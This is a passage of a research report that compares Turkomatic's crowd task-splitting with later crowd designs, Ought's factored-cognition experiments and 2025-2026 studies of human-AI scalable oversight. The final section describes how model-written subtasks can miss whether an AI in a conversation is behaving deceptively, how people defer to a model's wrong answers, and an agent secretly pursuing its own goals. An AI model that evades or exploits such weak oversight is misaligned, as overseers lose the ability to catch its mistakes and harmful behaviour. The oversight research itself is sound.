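| Worker's own checklist | 6.35 | 78% |
| Expert | 6.01 | 61% |

Both kinds of feedback led to significantly better ratings than no feedback, and the difference between them was not significant. Dow and colleagues point out that some of the improvement may have come from weaker writers leaving when they realised that someone would assess their work. Still, unlike the Turkomatic trial, the study had a control group, quasi-random assignment, a rater who didn't know the conditions, and 538 reviews to analyse.

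The expert spent about 60 hours on this over seven days, or roughly four minutes for each of the 881 reviews that weren't plagiarised. Dow and colleagues estimate that the reviews themselves cost about $220, and they put the going rate for a freelance writer at $10 to $15 an hour. At that rate, the expert's time was worth $600 to $900, around three to four times the cost of the reviews. An ordinary requester would have had less to do, because the experiment required the expert to read every group's reviews, including those of workers who got no feedback. Despite the long hours, breaks in the work meant that the expert didn't assess some reviews in time, and Dow and colleagues had to exclude 52 of the 207 participants as a result.

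A Turkomatic requester who read all nine pieces of a seven-task essay at the same speed would need about 37 minutes. That time would be worth $6 to $9 at the freelance rate, compared with $2.15 for the HITs. The estimate is rough, because a list of subtasks takes less time to read than a product review but may take longer to judge. It suggests that supervision, which Kulkarni and colleagues did not count, could easily be the largest cost of the job.

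They also didn't compare the tree with a single worker who received the same total pay. In the review study, an average review ran to 570 characters, so $1.50 bought about 3,400 characters, or some 600 words, from one person. At that rate, $2.15 would buy about 850 words. Reviewing your own phone is easier than arguing a case, and a single worker's essay might have been worse than the one from the tree. But a single writer doesn't need to divide the task or merge the results, and the requester has only one text to check. Without that comparison, a successful supervised tree shows that the method can produce an essay, but gives no reason to choose it over hiring somebody.

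### Restoring the conversation with the designer

Kulkarni and colleagues reasonably defend intervention by comparing it to working with a hired designer. The client sees a draft and objects to parts of it, and the designer revises. A crowd that plans without supervision has no such exchange. On this view, the requester's edits restore a normal part of design work, and needing them doesn't show that the method has failed.

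The argument is strongest for open-ended requests. Someone who asks for a blog has probably not decided how many posts it should have or who will read it, and may discover a preference only after seeing a plan that ignores it. No worker could have planned for a preference the requester hadn't formed. The argument is much weaker for the list of department chairs, where the requester knew from the start what a correct answer looked like.

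Editing a tree also differs from talking to a designer, who can remember an objection for the rest of the project. In Turkomatic, the requester learns from each round, but a rejected HIT goes to another worker, who may not know what was wrong with the previous answer. Unless the requester also rewrites the instructions, the new worker can make the same mistake.

Explaining more would help, but it takes time. In *Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks*, Salehi, Teevan and colleagues (2017) observe that the communication a complex task requires can be more work than it is worth. They therefore compared several ways of passing information to workers and included the requester's effort in the comparison. Measuring effort the same way would show whether Turkomatic's requesters saved any by restoring the conversation, or would have done better to design the workflow themselves.

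### Letting workers make the repairs

Some workers tried to repair the Turkomatic jobs by emailing unsolicited corrections to the requester, although the system paid only for completed HITs. Kulkarni and colleagues proposed letting motivated workers like these edit the tree, which would leave the requester with less monitoring to do.

A worker is sometimes better placed than the requester to notice a problem. A worker merging two sections sees that they contradict each other, and one about to list landmarks may know that the list already exists. With editing rights, either worker could fix the plan immediately instead of emailing the requester, who may not read the message before the next HIT goes out.

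But the cancellation rules make this risky. In the example above, one worker's change to a serial introduction would cancel twelve HITs of other people's work and cost the requester $1.65. A confident worker could also be wrong. One who took "chairs" to mean furniture might see a list of professors, conclude that another worker had misunderstood, and replace the list.

It would also be hard to tell which workers deserve the right. Sending a useful correction is a good sign, but workers' opinions of their own work are unreliable. In the review study, people who used the checklist rated their reviews 1.8 points higher than the expert did. Dow and colleagues also paid other Mechanical Turk workers to rate the same reviews, but their ratings agreed only weakly with the expert's and didn't distinguish the three groups. A hired copy editor agreed with the expert somewhat better.

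A safer arrangement is to let workers propose changes and have somebody else approve them. *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues) describes a 2017 system that does this with experts hired through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The experts fill roles in a hierarchy, such as interface designer or team lead. Any of them can copy the project's current structure, add a task or change its requirements, and submit the new version to the people above them for review. They also submit finished work to the level above, where a reviewer accepts it or sends it back with comments. In Turkomatic, the equivalent reviewer would be the worker who divided the larger task into smaller ones, but that worker had no further part in the job.

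*MobileWorks* (Kulkarni, Gutheim and colleagues, 2012), another project involving Kulkarni and Hartmann, also moved some oversight to the workers. The platform abandons the open marketplace, lets workers manage their peers, and routes tasks to people with the right expertise so that the work finishes within a set time. This routing could also have helped with tasks that no Turkomatic worker wanted, which a requester could only rewrite or post again.

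Valentine and colleagues give a reason to doubt that hiring better workers would be enough. They argue that workers on small tasks often lack the context to write correct new steps, which fits what happened in Turkomatic. But in their own early pilots, teams of experts who followed a fixed workflow also kept failing at complex, open-ended goals, because nobody could break the goals down fully in advance. The later system kept the experts and let them change the plan as they worked. Valentine and colleagues report that three organisations built this way succeeded, on projects that included product design, software and a game. Each had a leader with the final say over every change, so even skilled workers did not run the project alone.

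## Other designs in which workers choose the split

Turkomatic's workers decided whether to split a task, how to split it and how to combine the results. Between 2011 and 2017, other researchers gave workers a smaller share of these decisions or replaced the tree with a different structure. Most of their tests were also small, but several compared two ways of doing the same job, which makes their results easier to interpret.

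### A worker's outline in a designer's workflow

In CrowdForge, a 2011 system by Aniket Kittur and colleagues, the designer does most of the planning, setting up stages for dividing the job, working on the pieces and combining them. To produce an article, one worker writes an outline, other workers collect facts for each heading, and others turn the facts into paragraphs. The stages are the same every time, but the worker who writes the outline decides how many pieces there are and what each one covers.

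Kittur and colleagues also paid individuals to write whole articles, keeping the total wages about the same. Readers rated the group-written articles somewhat higher on average. The Turkomatic trials had no such comparison. The higher ratings support dividing the writing among several people, but they are little evidence about leaving the whole plan to them, because the designer had already chosen the steps.

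In this design, a worker who gets a heading that is too large can't split it further unless the designer has added another dividing stage. This stops the tree of subtasks from growing without limit, but the designer has to guess how much division a topic needs before anyone has written the outline.

### Splitting a list

*Crowdsourcing General Computation* (Zhang, Horvitz and colleagues, 2011) describes a design closer to price-divide-solve. Its system, TurkSort, has Mechanical Turk workers sort a list using quicksort, a standard computer algorithm. To sort nine tiles in different shades of grey, for example, one worker picks a tile of middling darkness, called the pivot, and another puts the darker tiles on one side of it and the lighter tiles on the other. Each side is then a shorter list that a worker can either sort or split again. Once the shorter lists are in order, joining them end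 to end gives the full sorted list.

Workers choose which of these jobs to do, so the splitting stops when somebody decides to sort a list instead of dividing it. The same decision ended a branch in Turkomatic, but it is much safer here because every split produces shorter lists. Even if the pivot is the darkest of the nine tiles, the remaining list has only eight. Merging takes no judgement, and nobody has to write instructions for other workers, because every worker gets the same kind of job with a different list.

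Mistakes can still have lasting effects. If a worker puts a light tile on the dark side, later workers will never compare it with the tiles it belongs among. Zhang and colleagues also expected trouble with lists of items such as restaurants, since people may find it hard to name one of middling quality.

TurkSort was running in 2011, but Zhang and colleagues described it as ongoing work. They show one list of grey tiles in mostly correct order and don't report error rates, costs or the number of splits.

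They did later measure whether a short note from one worker helps the next. Zhang (2012), in *Computational Environment Design*, reports an experiment with the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board until they are in order. Each worker earned five cents for a single move. In one version, workers saw only the board. In the other, they also saw the previous worker's move and a brief explanation of it. Each puzzle ran until someone solved it or it reached 100 moves:

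| What the worker saw | Medium puzzles solved | Hard puzzles solved | Average moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 55.9 |
| The board and the last worker's explanation | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 38.6 |

The real difference in moves is probably larger, because the six unsolved puzzles count as only 100 moves each. A serial division in Turkomatic passed on the previous worker's answer but didn't ask for the reasoning behind it, and a sentence or two of explanation would have added little work. The benefit might be smaller for an essay, though, because a puzzle has one goal that everybody understands, and a worker can test the advice against the board. Some workers rejected the advice they received and suggested another route.

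### Plans with only one level

*Crowdsourcing General Computation* also proposes a system for open-ended requests, such as how best to help a loved one just diagnosed with Lou Gehrig's disease. Only the first part was running, in which each worker saw the steps suggested so far, added one more and explained why it would help. One worker suggested reading *Tuesdays with Morrie*, a memoir about a man with the disease, which the person asking could do immediately. Another suggestion, "Research the disease", was much broader.

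Zhang and colleagues proposed asking other workers whether each step was ready to act on or needed splitting, and asking the same question about each new step. Workers would then solve the pieces and perhaps combine them. This design would have been very close to Turkomatic, but its recursive part was only a proposal.

*Towards Large-Scale Collaborative Planning* (Law and Zhang, 2011) introduced CrowdPlan, which also collects a list of goals and has a search engine do the rest. A user enters a "mission", such as wanting to live a healthier life. For $0.10, a worker reads the mission and the existing goals, adds a new goal such as "exercise", and writes a search query for it, perhaps "best bike routes". The program collects up to ten goals this way, then pays five workers $0.10 each to cross out queries that are unlikely to help. At these prices, a full plan costs at most $1.50 before fees.

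The program gives more weight to workers who open the search results before judging a query. For each query it calculates

**removal score = all rejections + rejections by people who opened the results − approvals by people who opened the results**

and drops the query if the score is 3 or more. Two people who open the results and reject the query add 4 points between them, and one who opens them and approves takes 1 away, so that query goes. Unlike Turkomatic's voters, CrowdPlan's reviewers can see what a query leads to, because running a search costs almost nothing.

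In the final version of Law and Zhang's design, workers write a flat list of goals instead of starting with a few broad ones and dividing each further. Law and Zhang chose this because workers in a pilot didn't think at that broad level and often wrote goals that needed no more splitting. Zhang gives no numbers for the pilot, but it suggests that crowds don't naturally plan from the top down, as Turkomatic's procedure requires them to.

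Fourteen people supplied two missions each to test the system. For every mission, ten Mechanical Turk workers rated the search results from 0 to 3 for relevance, and half of them also saw the goal behind each query. The average was 1.93 with the goals and 1.75 without, a small but statistically significant difference. One query for someone who wanted to spend more time outdoors was "ALTA", the name of a tennis organisation. The query looks irrelevant unless the reader knows this and knows that the goal was to take up tennis. Turkomatic workers faced the same problem when they received a subtask without its purpose.

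The fourteen people then compared the plans with an ordinary search engine. Seven preferred the plans, some because the list included things they hadn't thought of, and seven preferred the search engine. They always used the search engine first, which may have affected their opinions. Like the to-do plans in the TaskGenies experiments, these plans went back to the person who had asked, and no worker had to carry one out.

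### A shared plan instead of a tree

In Mobi, a 2012 system for planning day trips, all workers edit the same itinerary rather than working on separate branches. One screen shows them the requester's wishes, a list of everyone's ideas, the current schedule and a map. They can add, move or remove activities and change their length, and the program recalculates the times and routes after every change.

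The requester describes the trip in ordinary language and can also set rules, such as at least two hours of "cool art" or exactly one "lunch". Workers decide what counts as cool art by labeling each activity with the requester's categories, and the program can then add up the hours. When the schedule breaks a rule, an item at the top of the list explains the problem to workers and suggests a fix, such as adding a lunch activity.

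Zhang tested the effect of these to-do items on trips to eight American cities. Workers planned each trip once with the to-do items and once without them, and the order was reversed for half of the cities. A worker earned $0.15 for making at least one edit, however small. Plans needed an average of 16.5 HITs with to-do items and 39.5 without them before they first met all the requester's numerical rules, which comes to about $2.48 and $5.93. The $5.93 is a lower bound, because some of the plans without to-do items never met all the rules.

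Workers often built on each other's suggestions. In the version with to-do items, 72% of their edits to existing ideas were to ideas somebody else had proposed. A few workers tried to earn more by spreading one HIT's work over three, creating an activity in the first, filling in its details in the second and adding it to the schedule in the third. Zhang saw no harm to the finished plans from this.

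Ten people who were about to travel used the system for their own trips. They rated the suggested activities 4.03 out of 5 on average, and all ten said that the itinerary met most or all of their requirements. Three followed the plan or used some of its ideas on the trip. One complained that the day was far too full, and another that it involved too much travel across the city. When the researchers entered two such complaints as new to-do items, workers started fixing the plans within a few HITs. The complaints stayed on the screen for later workers, unlike the reason for a rejection in Turkomatic.

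### When the parts depend on each other

Zhang argues that an itinerary is hard to divide because each choice affects the others. Suppose a visitor has eight hours in a town, and three workers separately plan three hours each of museums, food and walking. The combined plan takes nine hours plus travel, so the merge worker has to cut something, and cutting a museum may leave lunch far from the remaining stops.

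A planner could give each worker a time limit, such as three hours for museums, one for food and three for the walk, with an hour left for travel. This keeps the day within eight hours, but the museum worker can't use some of the walk's time if the best exhibition takes four hours. The planner also can't know how much travel time to allow until the workers have chosen the places.

Making the subtasks serial only partly solves the problem. The food worker can choose a restaurant near the museum, but if every restaurant there is closed, the museum worker has already finished. A requester could change the museum, but that would cancel the work that followed. In a shared plan, the food worker can change both the museum and the restaurant.

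Zhang also cites research finding that people planning errands tend to move back and forth between details and the overall plan, and that a detail often makes them reconsider an earlier decision. Workers in a task tree can't do this, because a worker near the bottom can't revise a division near the top.

Dependence between parts doesn't by itself rule out a tree, however. Zhang counts essays among the difficult cases because tone, length and balance depend on the whole text, yet the one success among the five published unsupervised Turkomatic jobs was an essay. This is probably because an editor can smooth out the tone of three finished sections without starting again, whereas fitting nine hours of activities into eight means changing the plan. A tree is therefore a reasonable choice if a merge worker can easily repair the conflicts, but not if each repair would send several people back to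 work.

Everyone working on a shared plan has to understand it, which limits how large it can be. The four itineraries that Zhang describes in detail had between 10 and 13 activities, few enough for a worker to take in before making a $0.15 edit. A plan with hundreds of parts would take far longer to read than to change, so some division would be necessary. Zhang suggests later research on combining shared plans with ordinary workflows.

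None of this shows that Mobi would beat a task tree in a fair test. Workers used the same shared plan in both versions of the experiment, so the result supports the to-do items, not the sharing. Comparing Mobi's finished trips with Turkomatic's failed road trip doesn't settle the question either, because Mobi's designers had already worked out much of how to plan a trip. They built a tool for that one kind of request, with maps and travel times, whereas Turkomatic accepted any request and gave workers a text box.

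### Software that checks the crowd's plan

Talamadupula and Kambhampati (2013), in *Herding the Crowd*, see Mobi's rule checker as a very simple automated planner and argue for more capable ones. Their proposed software would read the workers' suggestions, look for goals that nobody had covered and recommend changes. In their example of a three-hour campus tour, if a worker suggested visiting the student union at lunchtime for the entertainment, the software would have to identify the action, the time and the goal.

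The planning software would also have less information than the workers. If it were designed to save time, it might flag a tour that crosses the campus twice, even though the visitor asked to see the campus. Talamadupula and Kambhampati therefore want the software to give advice that workers can ignore. Their paper makes the case for this approach without a new experiment. In *AI-MIX*, Manikonda, Chakraborti and colleagues extended the idea with a system for steering workers towards better plans.

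*Herding the Crowd* also compares several designs by what they leave to people. CrowdPlanr starts with a fixed set of actions, such as visits to Italian cities, and asks workers only about their order. Cobi collected preferences from organisers, authors and attendees to schedule a large conference. A 2012 proposal by Lasecki and colleagues came closer to letting workers build a tree. Workers planning a trip would start with four subtasks and add more beneath them, but nobody had implemented the design when Talamadupula and Kambhampati wrote.

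Checks like these would have caught some of Turkomatic's problems. A program could warn that two branches were listing landmarks, or that nobody had planned a place to sleep. Judging the quality of an essay's argument would be much harder to automate.

### Passing on part of an accepted task

*Subcontracting Microwork* (Morris, Bigham and colleagues, 2017), co-written by Kulkarni, who had also worked on Turkomatic, suggests letting a worker who has already accepted a task decide how to split it. In the version called task management, this worker keeps some parts, hands others to secondary workers, and is responsible for approving or combining the results. A worker who divided the task badly would therefore have to deal with the consequences, which a Turkomatic planner never did.

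The researchers simulated the choice on Mechanical Turk rather than building such a system. They gave 200 workers a task with three parts: captioning a one-minute video, writing a 100-word response and recording the response aloud. Everyone received $0.50 plus a bonus for each part they completed. Workers had to do at least one part and could name any others they would prefer the researchers to give to somebody else.

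Of the 200 workers, 72% wanted to pass on at least one part. Only 11% gave up the captioning and 23% the writing, but 65% gave up the recording. The main reasons were:

| Main reason | Choices to pass a part on | Choices to keep a part |
|---|---|---|
| Skills or equipment | 22% | 9% |
| Money | 38% | 64% |
| Interest in the work | 40% | 27% |

Some workers had no microphone, and one didn't want to record because of a speech impediment. Others just didn't want to write a critique. Morris and colleagues randomly set the bonus at $0.50, $1.00 or $2.00 per part and found no significant effect on which parts workers passed on. With about 67 workers at each price, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A worker without a microphone would refuse the recording at any of these prices, much as a worker who can't program would refuse Turkomatic's Java request.

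The simulation also left out the hardest parts of delegation. The researchers had already divided the task, so workers didn't have to find a sensible split, write instructions, check anyone's work or merge it. The results show that many workers would like to drop a part they dislike, but not that they could manage someone else's work on it.

Morris and colleagues also worry that a primary worker could repost a task unchanged at a lower price and keep the difference. One rule they suggest for live help would pay the helper half of the original wage, multiplied by the fraction of the task's duration they helped for. Someone who helped for half of a $2.00 task would earn $0.50. If helpers could subcontract, pay would shrink at every level, which Turkomatic avoided by offering the full $0.20 each time. Morris and colleagues also warn that dividing small tasks further could leave secondary workers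 with even duller and worse-paid jobs. They recommend telling those workers when a task comes from another worker and giving them a way to report unfair pay.

In 2017, six years after the first Turkomatic paper, Morris and colleagues still used Turkomatic as their example of workers breaking tasks into subtasks. This suggests that it had few successors by then, although they may have chosen it because one of them had worked on it. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a field that had moved towards using algorithms to manage workers, with task delegation as one of its three main areas. Neither paper rules out a later system in which paid workers split tasks recursively.

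## How close the design comes to factored cognition

Factored cognition is the research question of whether people can break complex thinking into small, meaningful pieces and do each piece separately. Ought, a non-profit research lab, spent the second half of 2018 on this question (Ought, 2018). The lab wanted pieces that were "mostly context-free", so that somebody could handle one without knowing the whole problem. The Turkomatic worker who listed IKEA chairs worked in much the same way, without knowing the whole problem, although nobody had planned this.

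### Workspaces and budgets

In a May 2018 talk, Ought described a system of workspaces. Each workspace holds one question, and the person working on it can write an answer, make notes or ask a sub-question. A sub-question opens a new workspace for somebody else, who has the same options. The answer goes back to the workspace that the sub-question came from.

Suppose the question is how a visitor without a car should spend a Monday in a small town. The person who gets it might first ask which sights are open on Mondays. If the answer is a castle and a museum, they can ask how to reach the castle by bus, and then whether the timetable leaves time for both. They write each question after reading the previous answer, so they can change the plan as they go.

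Each person works for a short time, such as 15 minutes, and sees nothing from other workspaces except the question and the answers to their own sub-questions, all in writing. If every workspace goes to a different person, nobody can build up a private understanding of the problem over several hours.

Each workspace also has a budget, which the person divides among the sub-questions. If the original question has an hour and each workspace uses 90 seconds of it, the tree can have at most 40 workspaces. If material is too long to fit in a question, such as a book, people can pass a pointer to text stored elsewhere.

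Ought points out that people could in principle run any computer algorithm through factored cognition. If a group fails at a problem, it is therefore because people working briefly on separate pieces can't find the right steps, not because workspaces can't carry them out. Planning is then the difficult part, as it was for Turkomatic's workers.

The idea interested researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, because a tree of people might produce training examples for a system more capable than any one person. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person answers questions with the help of a few others, and a model learns to imitate the whole group. Copies of the model become the helpers in the next round. The training step matters because full trees soon become too large to staff. If every workspace asks two sub-questions, a tree with 20 levels below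 the root has more than two million workspaces. At 15 minutes each, they would take one person about 60 years of non-stop work.

People would have approved the kind of reasoning behind each answer. Ought considered this a much better starting point than training a system only on its results, though far from a guarantee of good behaviour. The scheme works only if the thinking can be split into parts.

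### The two designs side by side

Research on crowdsourcing and research on factored cognition have mostly developed separately. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) surveys 107 papers on crowd workflows and on chains of language-model calls, and describes Turkomatic's recursive dividing step. There seems to be no published comparison of Turkomatic with factored cognition, so the comparison below is original to this report.

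| | Workspaces | Turkomatic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to split | The person working on the question | A worker who judges whether $0.20 is enough |
| Who writes the parts | The same person, one question at a time if they like | Whoever takes the divide HIT, all at once |
| Who combines the answers | The person who asked the sub-questions | Whoever takes the merge HIT |
| What people can see | The question, the notes and the answers to its sub-questions | The task, earlier answers in a serial division and an outline of the whole tree |
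| What stops growth | A budget that sub-questions have to share | A yes to the price question |
| How people check work | The asker reads each answer and can ask more | A verifier in 2011, votes in 2012, and the requester's edits |
| Who takes part | In the main trials, people from AI research organisations | Mostly anonymous paid workers |

Turkomatic is arguably the closest that crowdsourcing has come to factored cognition. It accepted open-ended requests in plain language and let participants choose how to split them, to any depth. Answers then passed back up the tree. Other crowd designs lacked at least one of these features. CrowdForge's designer fixed the stages in advance, TurkSort could only split lists, and Mobi had everyone edit a single plan. Turkomatic's loop would also translate easily into workspaces, where a worker who said yes to the price question would write an answer and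 one who said no would write sub-questions.

Turkomatic allowed a simple form of what Ought calls meta-reasoning, or using the system to work out how to split a problem. In Ought's design, someone in a workspace can ask "What approach should we take?" and then ask another person to carry out the answer. A Turkomatic planner could do the same with two serial subtasks. The division into "think about what to write" and "write it down" looks like a clumsy attempt at this.

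Turkomatic differs too much from factored cognition, though, for its results to transfer directly. In a workspace, the person who splits the question also reads the answers. If they learn that the bus to the castle doesn't run on Mondays, they can ask about another sight. In Turkomatic, the planner had to write every subtask before seeing any results, and the merge worker couldn't ask a follow-up question.

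Kulkarni and colleagues showed workers an outline of the whole tree because the lack of context was causing mistakes, whereas Ought withheld context to find out whether people could manage without it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report wide agreement that giving workers the wider context is critical for coherent results, although it also makes instructions more complicated. Workers' success with the full outline in view is weak evidence that isolated workers could have done the same job. A Turkomatic worker could also take several HITs in the same job and remember the earlier ones.

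Most Turkomatic requests also involved writing or looking things up. Writers don't record most of the choices they make, whereas the goal of factored cognition is to write such steps down. In one version of its experiments, Ought considered limiting each workspace to about 400 characters of text in and out. The average product review in the feedback study by Dow and colleagues was 570 characters long, which would exceed that limit.

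Pay is another difference. A test of whether thinking can be split up needs people who are trying to split it well. But as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note, workers paid only for finishing tasks have a reason to hurry and settle for an answer that is barely good enough.

One of the main questions in Ought's talk was whether many short contributions could match what one person achieves by working on a problem for longer. Testing this requires a comparison with a single person, which the Turkomatic trials didn't include, so even the successful jobs don't show whether short contributions can match that person's work.

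### Mosaic and Relay

Ought built two web applications for experiments with people and reported on them at the end of 2018. The lab called these experiments exploratory and said they weren't meant to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

The first application, Mosaic, used trees of workspaces. Over about two months, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six sessions, participants worked on SAT reading comprehension questions. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace and discussed strategy in a chat.

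A question that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic, or about twelve times as long. Because the sessions lasted only an hour, participants solved few of the questions they tried. Ought expected that participants could have solved many or all of them with more time, and felt confident that they could learn to do so reliably. The people who made this prediction had watched the sessions closely, but the sessions didn't test it.

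The 90-second limit seems to have caused some of the trouble. It made participants frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting text instead of time. The lab also added "oracles", people with full background information and no budget limit, who answered the sub-questions that would reveal least about decomposition. Oracles save time, but they make a success harder to interpret because some answers come from people who know the whole problem.

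Scheduling caused problems too. Ought had planned to have a person decide who should work on what, but this was harder than expected, so Ought used a program instead. Turkomatic had automated scheduling from the beginning.

Relay, the second application, had participants work in sequence instead of in a tree. Each participant worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and then left notes for the next one, much as readers in the handwriting workflow passed on their best guesses. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing programs. Ninety-eight people signed up, and participants made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four of them.

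Participants solved four of the 40 puzzles, but each puzzle got only about seven attempts on average, or 70 minutes of work. The experiment had no comparison group of individuals with 70 minutes each, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from dividing the work. Ought also noticed that some participants couldn't have solved these puzzles alone.

Relay participants at first tried to make as much progress as possible in their ten minutes. It usually took them several attempts to learn to make a small contribution and leave the problem in better shape for the next person. It helped to restate the problem in simpler terms, write tests for parts of the solution and mark which tasks were ready to do. Participants couldn't be sure that code written by strangers earlier in the relay was free of bugs, and sometimes it wasn't. Ought responded by moving to small teams that worked together repeatedly.

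Turkomatic's planners had no such chance to learn, because they normally never found out whether anyone had understood their subtasks.

At the end of 2018, Ought's overall impression was that factored cognition was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The lab hesitated to conclude even that much, and thought the experiments probably hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem.

### Splitting tasks for oversight in 2025 and 2026

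More recent experiments usually have a language model split the task, as in the recursive system by Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues. When people take part, they answer or check some of the pieces. Researchers hope this will help with oversight (checking an AI system's work for mistakes or harmful behaviour) when the work is too long or difficult for one person to judge.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with people from Prolific who had no special expertise. GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of nearly nine subtasks and answered them. Whenever its stated confidence in an answer was below 0.8, a person had to answer that subtask. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

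The effect on accuracy depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Questions | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Long reading passages (QuALITY) | +25 |
| Expert-level academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 |
| Facts to look up (FACTS Search) | +10 |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | 0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 |

These samples are small because Xu and colleagues tried subtasks only on the questions where the model was least confident, about a tenth of each dataset in the table. That leaves about 30 reading questions and 15 science questions, some of which they set aside for calibration. The gain on reading passages is also weak evidence about people, because only 0.5% of those subtasks went to a person. For fact-finding, the share was nearly half.

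The deception results have a clearer explanation. In one example, the question was whether the AI in a conversation about gardening was behaving suspiciously, but when the model split up the conversation, it wrote subtasks only about the gardening advice. People could have answered every subtask correctly without getting any closer to answering the question. Turkomatic's workers made the same kind of mistake when they wrote subtasks that left out the purpose of the request.

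It is also unclear how independent the human answers were. Xu and colleagues write in one place that participants saw the model's proposed answers and in another that they didn't. This matters because people who see a plausible answer may simply accept it.

In a follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini state the overall objective, split the task and explain why each subtask mattered. The model could split unresolved subtasks again. People saw its confident answers as suggestions they could edit, and they filled in the rest. With three people voting on each question, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%.

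That small rise hides two larger changes in opposite directions. The table converts the reported rates into counts per 1,000 questions, with rounding:

| Gemini's own answer | Questions | People right, without help | People right, with subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 634 | 492 | 565 |
| Wrong | 366 | 132 | 80 |

People agreed with the model more often when it was right, but they corrected far fewer of its mistakes, and correcting mistakes is the main reason to involve people in oversight. Shi and colleagues treat these as observational comparisons, so something other than the subtasks may explain part of the change. On one set of questions about cultural knowledge, the model had already answered 96% of the subtasks, and most participants had nothing left to fill in. They were reviewing a finished answer in pieces rather than planning or solving one.

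Smaller pieces may also not always be easier to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI agent is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts could disagree about this even though it is only a subtask of a larger safety assessment. Splitting helps as long as people can judge the pieces more accurately than the whole, but it is an open question whether they can do so in difficult alignment research.

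*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a method for tasks that don't split easily. It keeps the task whole and divides the supervision by area of expertise. A specialist who can't identify the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one, and a model can learn from that judgment.

### Bad splitting or unsplittable work

Turkomatic may have failed on some requests because they need thinking that can't be split into separate pieces. Or the requests may have been possible to split, but untrained workers in a hurry did it badly.

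The strongest evidence that bad splitting caused the failures is that the graduate students succeeded with all three of their requests. If those requests couldn't be split, the students should have failed too. The very small language-model replication also supports this explanation. But the students could probably remember earlier parts of a job, so their success shows only that a few people who understand the overall job can split these requests, which is easier than what factored cognition requires.

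The mistakes also look like poor planning. A list of department chairs is easy to divide by university, and nothing about the request makes a list of furniture a likely result. "Acquire a writing utensil or a computer" is a bad subtask for any essay. In the TaskGenies experiment, a better procedure improved plans at the same price, so at least some bad plans came from how workers planned, not from the requests.

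The road trip is the best candidate for a task that doesn't split well, because its parts depend so much on each other. But the problem may lie more in fixed plans than in splitting. People in workspaces could choose a route, ask about hotels along it, and go back to ask for another route if there were no hotels. The expert teams that Valentine and colleagues observed had similar trouble when they followed a fixed workflow, and did better once they could change it.

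Ought's experiments partly fit both explanations. The Mosaic participants were capable people who discussed their methods, and they still took about twelve times as long as one person, so splitting slows work considerably even without careless workers. But they did solve some questions, and their methods were still improving when the report came out. The frantic pace of the 90-second sessions also suggests that a short time limit can hurt the work of skilled people.

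No experiment separates the effects of haste and lack of training. The graduate students had more education than a typical worker, knew Mechanical Turk well and may have cared more about the result. Kulkarni and colleagues could have measured the effect of haste by paying ordinary workers several dollars per division and changing nothing else, and the effect of training by giving workers a short training exercise at the original pay.

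Bad splitting is clearly the better explanation for the three requests that the students completed. Ought, however, was most worried about harder problems, where people normally learn over a long time, such as a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader who has worked through the earlier chapters brings concepts and habits that are hard to write down, and it isn't obvious how a group could replace them if nobody may spend more than 15 minutes. None of the published Turkomatic requests came close to needing this kind of thinking. People routinely divide work like an essay or a list of names in an office, so we can't learn much about the textbook problem from either the crowd's failures or the students' successes.
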